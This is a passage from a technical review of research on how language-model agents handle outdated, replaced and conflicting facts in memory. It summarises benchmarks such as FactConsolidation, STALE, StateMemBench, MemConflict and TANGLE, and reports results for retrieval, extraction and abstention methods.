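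The simplified model also shows why language models don't always choose the last value. Many models represent distance by rotating their queries and keys, so a match can get stronger or weaker as the distance grows. In one worked example, the current value is one position before the question, the old value is five positions before it, and the odds favor the current value by about 6 to 1. Moving both values back five positions reverses the odds, even though their order stays the same. Real attention heads combine many such patterns and can learn to use order, so this explains at most part of the mixed effects of position.

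### Redirecting attention

If misdirected attention causes the error, redirecting it should make the error less common. Guo and colleagues used a program to identify the current and old values in each dialogue. They then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected attention heads. For comparison, they tested the unmodified model with a written reminder of the current value just before the question.

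| Model | Correct with no change | Attention redirected | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |

Making the same change to random heads or positions helped much less. However, a simpler version that changed the scores by a fixed amount raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy only from 40.5 to 41.7 percent, whereas the reminder raised it to 98.5 percent.

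That was the largest model used in any of these interventions. Commercial models are probably much larger, and outside researchers can't change their parameters, so nobody has shown that their errors have the same cause. The reminder doesn't require access to the parameters, but like the change in attention, it depends on software that has already identified the current value.

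## Tests built on numbered lists of replaced facts

Software can easily identify the current value when every entry in a store is numbered and the highest number always takes precedence. One widely used test works this way and includes the rule in its prompt, so researchers can count how often the model still gives the old value.

### The FactConsolidation task

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, a set of tests for agents with memory. One of its tasks, FactConsolidation, uses long numbered lists of short statements about people, places and works. The statements come from MQuAKE, a collection that pairs true facts with false, rewritten versions. The false version appears later in the list than the true one, with a higher number. In one list, statement 158 gives the capital of India as New Delhi,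 and statement 341 gives it as Grosseto, a town in Italy.

According to the prompt, newer facts have larger numbers, the newest fact settles any conflict, and the answer must come from the list, not the real world. The right answer is therefore Grosseto.

Single-step questions ("single-hop" in the benchmark) need one statement, while multi-step questions need a chain of them. *Contract Memory Compiler* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-step question about where Christian Abbiati's sport comes from. Abbiati is a football goalkeeper, but in the list he plays cornerback, cornerback is a position in field hockey, and field hockey comes from the Philippines.

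The four lists are about 6,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 262,000 tokens long, and each has 100 single-step and 100 multi-step questions. Qin and Lu counted 455 statements about 239 facts in the shortest list, which replaces 131 of those facts at least once. The longest has 18,332 statements about 8,445 facts and replaces 5,321. Most replaced facts have only two values, so the lists don't test interference from dozens of updates.

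The table shows some of the scores for the longest list in the fourth version of the paper, from June 2026. An answer counts as right if it contains the expected words.

| System | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, list in context | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, list in context | 60% | 5% |
| HippoRAG-v2, retrieval through a graph of linked facts | 54% | 5% |
| BM25 keyword search | 48% | 3% |
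| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, list in context | 43% | 2% |
| Mem0, memory software | 18% | 2% |
| Zep, memory software | 7% | 3% |

All the retrieval and memory systems in the table used GPT-4o-mini as their reader. Scores changed between versions of the paper. BM25 scored 56 percent on single-step questions in the first version, from July 2025, which did not yet include GPT-5-mini.

These figures combine several kinds of failure. GPT-4o can take in 128,000 tokens, less than half of the longest list, and the test software drops the beginning of any input that doesn't fit. Longer lists are harder even when they fit in full. The reasoning model o4-mini answered all the single-step questions and 80 percent of the multi-step ones on the shortest list, but only 61 percent of the single-step questions and 14 percent of the multi-step ones on the list of 32,000 tokens.

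Hu and colleagues also tried stronger instructions on GPT-4.1-mini. Telling it always to prefer the later fact raised its single-step score from 36 to 40 percent, a difference that could be chance with 100 questions. Telling it to replace a fact only when a later one explicitly denied it lowered the score to 28 percent. No statement in the lists denies an earlier one, so a model that obeyed the second instruction would keep the old value and get the question wrong. This is a simpler explanation for the drop than the one Hu and colleagues give, which is the extra mental load of a conditional rule.

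### One stale statement among four

A wrong answer on a long list may only mean that the reader model never received the right statement. On the two shorter lists, though, single facts are easy to retrieve. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested six memory systems and found the expected answer among the top ten results for every single-step question. The remaining question is what the reader model does with the right statement when it receives it.

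Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* in October 2026, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. From the shortest list, they took the 74 single-step questions where an older statement contradicts the newest one. For each question, they made two contexts of four statements each.

One question was who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The list contained a statement naming the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais, and a higher-numbered one naming Thomas Kyd, an English playwright who died more than a century before Beaumarchais was born. The first context contained the Kyd statement and three statements about other subjects. In the second, the Beaumarchais statement took the place of one of those three. The prompt included instructions to use only the supplied statements, even against ordinary knowledge, and an explanation that higher-numbered statements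 replace lower-numbered ones. Both models answered "Thomas Kyd" from the first context and "Pierre Beaumarchais" from the second.

On the 74 questions, both models scored 100 percent without the old statement. With it, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 44.6 percent and Qwen3-14B to 87.8 percent. In all 50 cases where a right answer became wrong, the wrong answer was the stale value under the official scoring. The two contexts were almost equally long, and the unrelated statements shared no content words with the question, so neither length nor the mere presence of other text explains the drop.

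This is the clearest evidence so far that a stale value lowers scores for reasons other than the space it takes up. It comes from two models in one family, and Qwen3-14B ran with its reasoning switched off. Poikarayil and colleagues also developed their prompt on the same 74 questions, which could have raised scores overall. But they used the same prompt with both contexts, so this can't easily explain the gap between them.

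Results differed with an earlier prompt that encouraged the answer "unknown". Given the new statement and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new value for 39 questions and "unknown" for 34. When the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, the model gave the new value for 9, the old value for 27 and "unknown" for 38. The old statement still reduced accuracy, but how often the model abstained depended on the wording of the prompt. In a working agent, an answer of "unknown" would at least lead someone to check.

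### More retrieved text

Poikarayil and colleagues also varied how much text the retriever supplied. They ranked the statements with BM25, added them in that order up to a limit, and then put them back in numerical order.

| List and limit | Average number of statements | All questions right | Right when an old value exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6K list, 64 tokens | 4 | 45% | 25.7% |
| 6K list, 128 tokens | 9 | 40% | 20.3% |
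| 6K list, 256 tokens | 17 | 36% | 16.2% |
| 6K list, 512 tokens | 34 | 32% | 12.2% |
| 32K list, 64 tokens | 4 | 69% | 55.6% |
| 32K list, 512 tokens | 33 | 58% | 34.9% |

The context always included the newest statement. On the shortest list, it also included the old statement even at the lowest limit, so larger contexts made the contradiction harder to resolve but did not introduce it. Between the lowest and highest limits on that list, 14 answers went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. Four of the 14 became "unknown" and the other ten became other wrong answers. On the 32K list, 18 answers went from right to wrong, all to the old value, and seven went from wrong to right.

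However, accuracy doesn't always fall when a model reads more text. In a separate run, Qwen2.5-7B scored 37 percent after reading the whole list of 455 statements, higher than when it read only the 34 that BM25 ranked highest. One possible reason is that BM25 picks statements that resemble the question, so a short selection may contain a larger share of statements that seem relevant but don't give the right answer. If a memory store already ranks the correction in the top four, passing thirty notes to the model to make sure the correction is included can reduce accuracy overall.

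### Finding the values and choosing between them

A reader that answers from retrieved notes has to find the statements that concern the question, decide which one is current, and ignore what it learned in training. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, split this work into two stages. If *q* is the question and *R* the retrieved text, a reader that does everything at once produces the answer *ŷ* in one step:

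*ŷ* = *F*(*q*, *R*).

The alternative is

*K* = *E*(*q*, *R*), then *ŷ* = *A_π*(*K*).

Here *E* is a language model that extracts every candidate answer with its number and is told not to choose among them. *K* is the resulting list. *A_π* applies a policy *π* to *K*. In this test, *π* takes the candidate with the highest number. For the billing service, *K* would contain 100 three times, with dates from 3 to 6 March, and 600 once, dated 20 March. A policy of taking the latest date would return 600.

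Reddy and Challaram compared three pipelines on the single-step questions. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, and the same ten retrieved statements for each question.

| Pipeline | 6K | 32K | 64K | 262K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63% | 70% | 75% | 61% | 67.2% |
| Model extracts, then model chooses | 70% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 76.0% |
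| Model extracts, then code chooses | 71% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 78.0% |

The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. Its results improved by 10.8 percentage points from the first row to the third. In the middle row, letting code choose instead of the model added only 2.0 points on average, and nothing on the longest list. The other 8.8 points came with the extraction step. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* nevertheless cites the full 10.8 points as the benefit of replacing the model's judgement with a fixed rule.

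The 205 cases with at least two candidates support this. Code chose correctly in 95.6 percent of them and the model in 89.8 percent. On the longest list, the two methods picked the same statement in all 59 such cases. So even a small, old model can usually apply a "newest wins" rule if it is given a short list of candidates and no other task.

The reason extraction helped so much is less certain. The direct pipeline also used a different prompt and output format, and a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Reddy and Challaram's explanation is that the direct reader has to do too much at once. But in the *Figaro* experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had only four statements to read, two of them plainly irrelevant, and still chose the old value more than half the time. Perhaps extraction helps because it turns claims about the world into rows of data, and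 a model asked for the row with the highest number may be less likely to draw on what it learned about Beaumarchais. Running the extraction step on the four-statement contexts would test this.

Using GPT-4o, a stronger model, raised the scores sharply, and extraction followed by code averaged 94.8 percent. For multi-step questions, Reddy and Challaram broke each question into steps and resolved the contradiction at each step before moving to the next. On the longest list, this method scored 27 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 41 percent with GPT-4o. Most failures began with a wrong extraction in the first step, which made the later steps wrong too. On the shortest list, the method lowered o4-mini's score from 80 to 52 percent, because the model could already work through the whole chain and the extra steps added more chances for error.

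### A test on conversations

The advantage disappeared on LongMemEval, a test that asks questions about long chat histories. Reddy and Challaram used its 45 questions about changed facts, replacing the statement number with the date of each chat session. GPT-4o-mini answered 29 correctly when it answered directly and 26 when it extracted candidates and code picked the newest. It got five questions right only with the direct method and two only with the extraction method, a difference well within chance.

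In all five losses, the pipeline found a newest value, but the question called for something else. Three were yes-or-no questions, where the pipeline returned the supporting fact without the word "yes" or "no". These failures are mostly a matter of format and would be easy to repair. The fourth question asked for the status before the current one, and the fifth needed a calculation over an earlier period. These two failures show a limitation of the policy, which would also fail on the billing store if somebody asked what limit Agent B had been using on 10 March.

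The test had only 45 questions, so it could also have missed a moderate benefit. It provides no evidence that the gains on numbered lists extend to ordinary conversations, but it doesn't rule that out.

### Leaving the old value out

Software could reduce this harm by removing stale statements before the model reads anything. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tested this on the shortest list in November 2026. A model grouped the statements about the same fact, and code kept only the highest-numbered statement in each group. GPT-4o-mini's score on single-step questions rose from 36 to 80 percent.

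On multi-step questions, removing all but the highest-numbered fact in each group lowered the score from 9 to 4 percent. The grouping step had often put different facts together, such as a person's sport and the country that sport comes from, so removal deleted facts that nothing had replaced. When the software handled one step of the question at a time, removal helped again, raising the score from 14 to 28 percent. The gains may be overstated because Vinayaka had adjusted the prompt after looking at errors on these same questions. On 100 new questions from the 32K list, the score was 20 percent without removal and 23 percent with it, which is inconclusive.

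A second experiment measured how such mistakes affect accuracy. Vinayaka wrote 530 questions about invented memories, each labelled as current or outdated, and then corrupted the labels at random for a sample of 204. With perfect labels, removing the outdated memories raised the accuracy of three models by 19 to 23 percentage points. When each label had a 50% chance of being wrong, removal lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Wrongly deleting a current fact did more damage than wrongly keeping an old one. Keeping every memory and only labelling it was also risky, because GPT-4o-mini followed the wrong labels and scored lower than it did with no labels.

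Whether to delete the old value therefore depends on how reliably the software can recognise it. Vinayaka recommends keeping everything unlabelled until someone has checked this on similar data. This still exposes the reader to the effect that Poikarayil and colleagues measured, but it is the smaller risk. A system described in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) takes a middle course by marking old versions as inactive while keeping them retrievable. With the model Kimi, it scored 59 percent on fact consolidation, against 41 and 45 percent for two other memory methods.

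Multi-step questions remain hard even when the replaced facts are removed. Song and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, every current fact from each list and no replaced ones. It correctly answered 95.25 percent of the single-step questions but only 22.5 percent of the multi-step ones. Most of the difficulty of the multi-step questions therefore comes from finding and combining the facts needed for each answer.

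An update can also change which other facts are relevant. Suppose a weekly meeting moves from Room A on floor 2 to Room B on floor 5, and somebody asks which floor it is on. A retriever that selects notes by the old room will supply Room A's floor, and correcting the room afterwards doesn't bring in Room B's. Song and colleagues' system first works out the current value of every fact and then follows the chain from the subject named in the question. It scored 78.25 percent on multi-step questions over all four lists, while the same reader scored 21.5 percent when they chose the notes by the old values and then updated those values. Both methods scored 97.25 percent on single-step questions.

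### A program that always keeps the last value

These systems all use language models, but the rule is simple enough for an ordinary program. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, October 2026) describes one with no language model or learned components. The program matches 35 sentence patterns, such as "The capital of X is Y", and keeps the last value for each fact, discarding the others. To answer a question, it finds a name from the question among the stored facts and follows up to six links, using fixed word cues.

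The program answered 642 of the 800 questions, or 80.25 percent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp developed it on the shortest list, then ran it unchanged on the other three, where it scored 74.5 percent. They also gave two language models all the questions, with the whole list in the context. The first four rows of the table give percentages for the program and the better of the two models. The last row gives the number of questions, out of 100 for each list, whose official answer breaks the benchmark's rule.

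| | 6K | 32K | 64K | 262K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, single-step | 100% | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| Program, multi-step | 95% | 62% | 73% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single-step | 99% | 98% | 98% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-step | 90% | 70% | 71% | 9% |
| Multi-step questions with an official answer that breaks the rule | 4 | 13 | 9 | 34 |

One question in the last row asks for the capital of the country that gave rise to the sport played by Rogério Ceni. The chain of facts in the list leads to India, and the last statement about India's capital gives it as Grosseto. The official answer is New Delhi, so a system that obeys the prompt is marked wrong.

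Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 questions, 60 of them multi-step, whose official answer cannot be reached using the last value of every fact but can be reached through a statement that a later one replaced. A likely cause is that the lists combine MQuAKE changes meant for separate questions, so a change made for one question breaks the chain of facts needed for another. MQuAKE's documentation warns that applying many of its changes at once can create conflicts between them.

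These questions limit how high a system that follows the rule can score. Following it perfectly would give a score of about 66 percent on the multi-step questions for the longest list, where Song and colleagues report 61 percent. Over all four lists, the maximum is about 85 percent for multi-step questions and 98 percent for single-step ones. Song and colleagues reached 78.25 and 97.25 percent, and when they ran Reddy and Challaram's method with a newer model, HY4-preview, it scored 98 percent on the single-step questions. Systems designed around the rule therefore have little room left to improve on this benchmark, and a further gain on the multi-step questions could mean that a system had started to break the rule.

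The faulty questions explain only part of the language models' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.4 percent of the 67 faulty questions right, compared with 84.7 percent of the questions the program solved. But on 43 of the 67 it gave neither the official answer nor the program's, so correcting the answer key would hardly change its score. It also failed on 98 questions the program solved, 61 of them on the longest list. A retrieval system with GPT-4o-mini did much worse. For 496 of the 800 questions, it retrieved every statement the program used, but it answered only 262 of those questions correctly.

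The program also provides a way to check whether the test depends on replacement. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp made it keep the first value of each fact instead of the last, it lost 526 of its 642 right answers, so the benchmark does test whether a system uses the later value. Hu and colleagues call this ability *selective forgetting*, which suggests a judgement about what is worth keeping, but a system needs only a table with one row per fact to answer a single-step question.

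Real notes are harder for such a program because they aren't limited to 35 sentence patterns, and because the last entry may repeat an old error.

### When the stale value is the true one

In these lists, the earlier statement is usually true in the real world and the later one is false, a feature that matters more for old errors and their corrections. The model's training therefore supports the stale value, and a model that answers "New Delhi" may be following an old note, its own prior or both.

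Poikarayil and colleagues measured this prior by asking Qwen2.5-7B the questions without the list. It correctly answered none of the 74 questions whose fact had been replaced, but 19 of the 26 whose fact had never changed. So training alone never produced the newer value for the questions in the equal-size swap. Many of those newer values are also absurd. Among the questions on which the model switched to the stale value, the list has Germany in Africa, Swedish as the official language of Japan, and Elvis Presley married to Charles the Bold, a duke who died in 1477.

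Still, the prior alone was not enough to cause the errors. Without the old statement in the context, both models gave the newer value every time, however absurd it was. The prior was visible in only one answer. When asked for the capital of France, Qwen2.5-7B gave Harare, as the list required, and then added Paris, which appeared nowhere in its context. The scoring counted this as correct because the answer contained "Harare".

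The old statement may have had its large effect because it agreed with the prior. Kortukov and colleagues similarly found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer from training when that answer also appeared in the prompt. Alternatively, any earlier value might compete with the newer one, whatever the model had learned. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the prior favoured the stale value in every question that included one. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names.

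FactConsolidation is an extreme version of one of the three cases described earlier, where the prior and the stale notes agree. When the prior supports the correction, the stale note should do less harm than it did in the swap. When the prior favours neither value, as with the billing limit, a drop from 100 to 44.6 percent could be a roughly correct estimate or far too pessimistic.

Reversing the lists would put Grosseto first and New Delhi second, as if someone had corrected a mistake. Scores would probably rise, but a high score on the reversed lists alone wouldn't show that a model had followed the numbers, because a model that ignored the list and answered from training would score just as well. The useful measure would be the difference in scores between the two orders for the same pair of values, which would be zero for a model that applied the rule.

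## Tests in which the change is implied or the conflict has no settled answer

Notes in a working store often don't show which earlier note they replace, unlike the statements in a numbered list. Suppose Agent C's note of 20 March had read, "Moved our billing account to the enterprise plan today." The note contains no request limit, so a rule that keeps the newest figure would keep 100. But limits usually depend on the plan, so 100 is probably out of date, and the store doesn't contain the new figure.

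The "newest wins" rule also fails when the newest note is wrong or when nothing in the store shows which note applies. Researchers published tests of all these cases in 2026.

### Changes that nobody states

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls a case like the enterprise plan an *implicit conflict*, in which a later message makes an earlier belief invalid but no message denies or corrects it. In the paper's main example, a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user writes, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday", and asks how to recover. If the user then wants a commute plan, the assistant has to work out that a broken leg rules out cycling for now.

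Preferring the newest message doesn't help here, because one message is about travel and the other about health, and each is the newest on its own subject. Similarity search ranks the old message higher because it is the only one about commuting. Deleting the old message would be wrong, since it will apply again once the leg heals.

The cycling case is a *propagated* conflict, in which a change to one fact undermines another. In the easier kind, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment.

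Language models wrote 400 such pairs of messages, half of each kind, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers turned each message into a conversation and placed the two among unrelated chats, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens. They then put three separate questions to each model, 1,200 in all:

- **Recognise:** "Based on the conversation history, does the user still commute by cycling?"
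- **Resist:** "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"
- **Adapt:** "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

The table shows the percentage of answers that passed. The last two rows are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini as their language model. LightMem is existing software, and CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype.

| System | Same fact: recognise | Same fact: resist | Same fact: adapt | Propagated: recognise | Propagated: resist | Propagated: adapt | Overall |
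|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best among the models without a memory system. It recognised 92 percent of the outdated beliefs when both messages concerned the same fact, but resisted only 30 percent of the questions that presupposed the old belief. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76 percent and adapted its advice in only 39 percent of cases. A model can thus recognise that a note is outdated and still base a plan on it. Some of these failures are mild, though. A model that gives an injured cyclist a bicycle maintenance plan has overlooked the injury, but the plan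 may still be useful while the cyclist recovers.

LightMem's records show that it retrieved the newer message for 67.8 percent of the questions that required adapted advice, but 78.6 percent of those answers still failed. These utilization failures affected about half of the questions that required adapted advice, compared with the 4 to 8 percent that Yuan and colleagues measured on ordinary questions with a newer model. LightMem also missed a chance to fix the problem earlier, when the new message arrived. The three closest stored entries included the outdated one in 60.5 percent of cases, but the software identified only 3.3 percent of those outdated entries as needing an update.

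When a message arrives, CUPMem looks for implied changes by searching older memories in areas the message could affect. For example, an injury leads it to check routines. A language model then keeps each memory, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown. The last option suits the enterprise plan, where the old limit is doubtful and nobody has recorded a new one. CUPMem resisted far more false premises than any other system, but it adapted its advice less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without a memory system. It also relies on a list of life areas that the researchers drew up in advance.

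### Stale beliefs that an answer never mentions

In August, Sun and He (2026) followed up directly on Chao and colleagues' test with *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, which studied why a model can recognise a change and still give advice that ignores it. Suppose a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas. A draft answer might suggest ferry trips and museums for rainy days without naming Seattle. A common way to check a draft is to list its claims and compare each with the evidence, but this draft doesn't state the outdated belief. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated belief for 88 percent of the recognition questions and all of the false-premise questions, but for only 38 percent of the open-ended ones. Giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the open-ended figure to 13 percent.

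Sun and He's system therefore starts from the memory, listing what has changed about the user and testing the draft against each current value. For every proposed change, a model must quote the memory once for the old value and once for the new one. Ordinary code then checks that both quotations are in the memory and that the new one appears later. If the draft depends on the old value, a model rewrites it.

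When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts, the score on all 1,200 STALE questions was 39.5 percent without checking, 68.6 percent with an earlier version of the system and 73.6 percent with the full one. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but no list of changes, scored 69.2 percent. The full system raised the score for adapted advice from 63.5 to 80.5 percent on same-fact conflicts and from 49 to 75.5 percent on propagated ones. Sun and He also report 87.9 percent for a version that was given all three questions about a scenario together, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because one of those questions asks outright whether the old belief still holds.

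In tests where nothing had changed, the full system also rewrote 80 percent of the answers, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that only repaired stale advice rewrote 3 percent and still scored 72.3 percent on STALE. On a separate set of 120 harder scenarios, the system did not improve accuracy.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the propagated conflicts, recast as cases in which an agent rejoins a team after an absence. Its method has a model list later events that might undermine a stored item, then checks each pair of item and event separately. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3 percent without the method and 88.8 percent with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 54.4 percent with it and 26.9 percent with the best of the simpler methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged only 46 percent on propagated conflicts in the original test, so the recast version may well be easier.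 In another test, where the replacements were explicit, the method did not consistently improve results. It also used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods, so it is worth using only if changes often go unstated.

### Answers that no single note contains

A change can also be explicit and still leave other entries out of date. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopper who orders 10 snack packs a week and calculates that two weeks will take 20. Later the shopper cuts the weekly amount to 7, and then asks how many packs to order for a two-week trip. The answer is 14, which isn't in any entry. A model that relies on the latest entry will be wrong whether it uses the latest total, 20, or the latest number, 7.

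In another scenario, the correct answer depends on the oldest message. A user sets a rule that a quarterly bonus under $1,900 stays in the checking account and one over $6,200 goes into a retirement account. One quarter the bonus is $7,017, and the user says it is going into the retirement account. The next bonus is $1,517, and the user asks for confirmation that it will go to the same place "like last time". Under the rule, it should stay in the checking account.

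This test, called StateMemBench, has 234 scenarios and 322 questions. Each scenario began as a small program of events, and replaying the program gives the right answer. The researchers also wrote simple programs that imitate careless readers. One answers with the most recent mention, another with the most frequent value, and a third repeats a stated total without recalculating it. The researchers built the traps from scenarios in which at least one of these programs got a different answer from the full replay. Some scenarios test the opposite mistake, which is replacing an older value because of a later passing mention.

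With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B each answered 14.9 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 nano answered 27.7 percent. In 64 percent of cases, DeepSeek gave the specific wrong answer the trap was meant to produce. The scores are low partly because Fan and colleagues kept a trap only if a weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell for it in at least three of five attempts, and because they tested mostly small models with reasoning switched off. They kept scenarios with a passing mention only if Haiku answered correctly, so the high scores on those scenarios don't show that models seldom overreact to new information.

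On a sample of 60 questions, a longer prompt raised the score of DeepSeek with the memory software Mem0 from 28.3 to 71.7 percent. The model had to write out the history of each relevant value and then apply four rules: later values replace earlier ones, standing rules outrank past cases, totals need recalculating, and a fact lapses only if it expires or someone explicitly replaces it. When the model instead wrote general notes of the same length, as a control, it scored 56.7 percent, so about a third of the gain came from the histories and rules. The rules also match the traps in the test. The last one would lower scores on STALE, because nobody explicitly withdraws the cycling commute.

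### Model judges and invented conversations

Open-ended advice has no single correct wording, so most of these studies used a language model as the judge. In STALE, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human graders on 95.8 percent of the answers compared. Sun and He found less agreement between two human annotators, who each graded 100 answers without knowing which system had produced them. Both favoured the repaired answers, but their agreement score was 0.126, little better than chance. Their grades therefore support the ranking of the systems more than the exact percentages. A second judge model, from another company, also found the improvement.

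Fan and colleagues reduced the judge's role by fixing three or four possible answers to each question in advance and hiding them from the model under test. The judge only had to match the model's response to one of them. In 28 percent of cases the response contained exactly one of the listed answers word for word, and in those cases a text search agreed with the judge 94.1 percent of the time. In other tests, judges had to decide why a model had failed, and they were less reliable. On 12 cases, half of them chosen because judges had disagreed, one person agreed with the judge 58 percent of the time and another 42 percent. Both attributed failures to outdated information less often than the judge did.

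Language models also wrote the conversations, and some of the inferences the conversations require are debatable. In one example from STALE, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds that relentless dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The model is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. A cautious model might reasonably ask whether the user has moved, and a judge might fail it for not recognising the move.

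The unrelated chats in STALE came from another collection, not from the same imaginary user. A real user's other messages might make the change easier to infer, by mentioning a cast, a bus pass or a physiotherapist, or harder, by mentioning old cycling trips. The researchers also rejected pairs with obvious signs of a contradiction, so the scores measure how models handle unstated changes, not how common such changes are.

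### A later statement that is false

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides conflicts into three types. In a *dynamic* conflict, the later statement is a true update. In a *static* conflict, the later statement is false and contradicts a fact that can't change, such as a birthplace. In a *conditional* conflict, both statements are true under different conditions, as when someone prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The researchers simulated 12 users, each with about 200,000 tokens of conversation, and tested six memory systems.

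| Memory system | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |

LangMem was best at updates but tied for last on static conflicts and came last on conditional ones, as one might expect of a system that readily replaces old values. When the researchers asked whether the history contained a contradiction, no system detected more than about 25 percent of the static conflicts. Memobase gave the right value in 42 percent of them but detected only 7 percent, so a system could often answer correctly without detecting the contradiction.

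The static conflicts are the most relevant to old errors because, as with a correction, the fact never changed. Tao and colleagues made the earlier value true and the later one false, but in the billing store the later value is the true one. A system that always kept the first value would do well on their static questions but reject Agent C's 600, while one that always took the latest would accept the 600 and fail the static questions. Order alone can't separate the two cases, so the system needs other evidence, such as who made each statement and how they knew.

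### Conflicts that the store cannot settle

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a test built from 541 conflicts that have no single right answer. In some, the answer depends on a circumstance that the question leaves out. For example, the best way to reach a colleague quickly may depend on the kind of work he is doing. In others, a user keeps adopting and abandoning a habit. In still others, two sources disagree and neither clearly has authority, as when a written insurance policy requires certain documents but someone has mentioned a verbal exception.

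Two judge models gave each response 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. None of the five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an average of 15 out of 20 points, even with all the relevant memories in the context. On a sample of 60 conflicts, one judge gave the models an average of 3.27 for noticing the conflict and 1.54 for asking for the missing information. When the conflict involved changeable habits, the models described the history accurately but scored below 0.7 for asking.

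The scoring may exaggerate this weakness, because a response that covers both possibilities well can still lose points for not asking a question. The human check was also fairly loose. It counted two people as agreeing if their scores were within one point on a five-level scale, and by that standard they agreed 85.8 percent of the time.

Fixed rules did not solve the problem, because taking the latest value, the majority value or the highest-ranked source always produces a definite answer, even when the evidence doesn't support one. In the conflicts that depended on circumstances, 28 percent of the majority votes were ties. Always asking isn't ideal either, because an agent can often do something useful in the meantime. For the insurance claim, it could gather the documents that the written policy requires and seek written confirmation of the exception. All three models tested matched their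 confidence to the evidence better when they first had to choose among six kinds of action, such as a conditional answer, a question or a reversible trial, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained little overall.

An agent can't report a conflict that its memory software has removed. Letta preserved every part of the conflict in 91.7 percent of cases, Mem0 in 69.1 percent and MemOS in 46.2 percent. But MemOS had the highest average score in Tao and colleagues' test, where every question had one right answer. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but being good at storing the right value doesn't seem to guarantee that a system will keep the evidence of a conflict.

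### When abstaining is worth it

Declining to answer helps only if the model declines mainly when it would have been wrong. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) tested this in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, using simulated people whose habits appear in five sources: a profile, a planner, self-reports, an activity log and a device log. Plans and self-reports tend to overstate exercise, for example, while device logs have gaps. Fixed rules determined the right answers, so no judge was needed.

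The best method was a small statistical program. It learned from labelled examples how often each source gives each answer when the truth is known, then combined the five reports into probabilities. It was right 80.3 percent of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could skip questions on which the leading answers were close, it answered 78.3 percent of them and got 85.3 percent of those right. The best language model's accuracy rose only from 70.0 to 71.0 percent when it could abstain, because it still answered 95.4 percent of the questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 never abstained. As in the forced-choice tests of repeated claims, permission to abstain had little effect on the language models. The comparison favours the statistical program because it had learned from labelled data about similar people, which few memory stores have.

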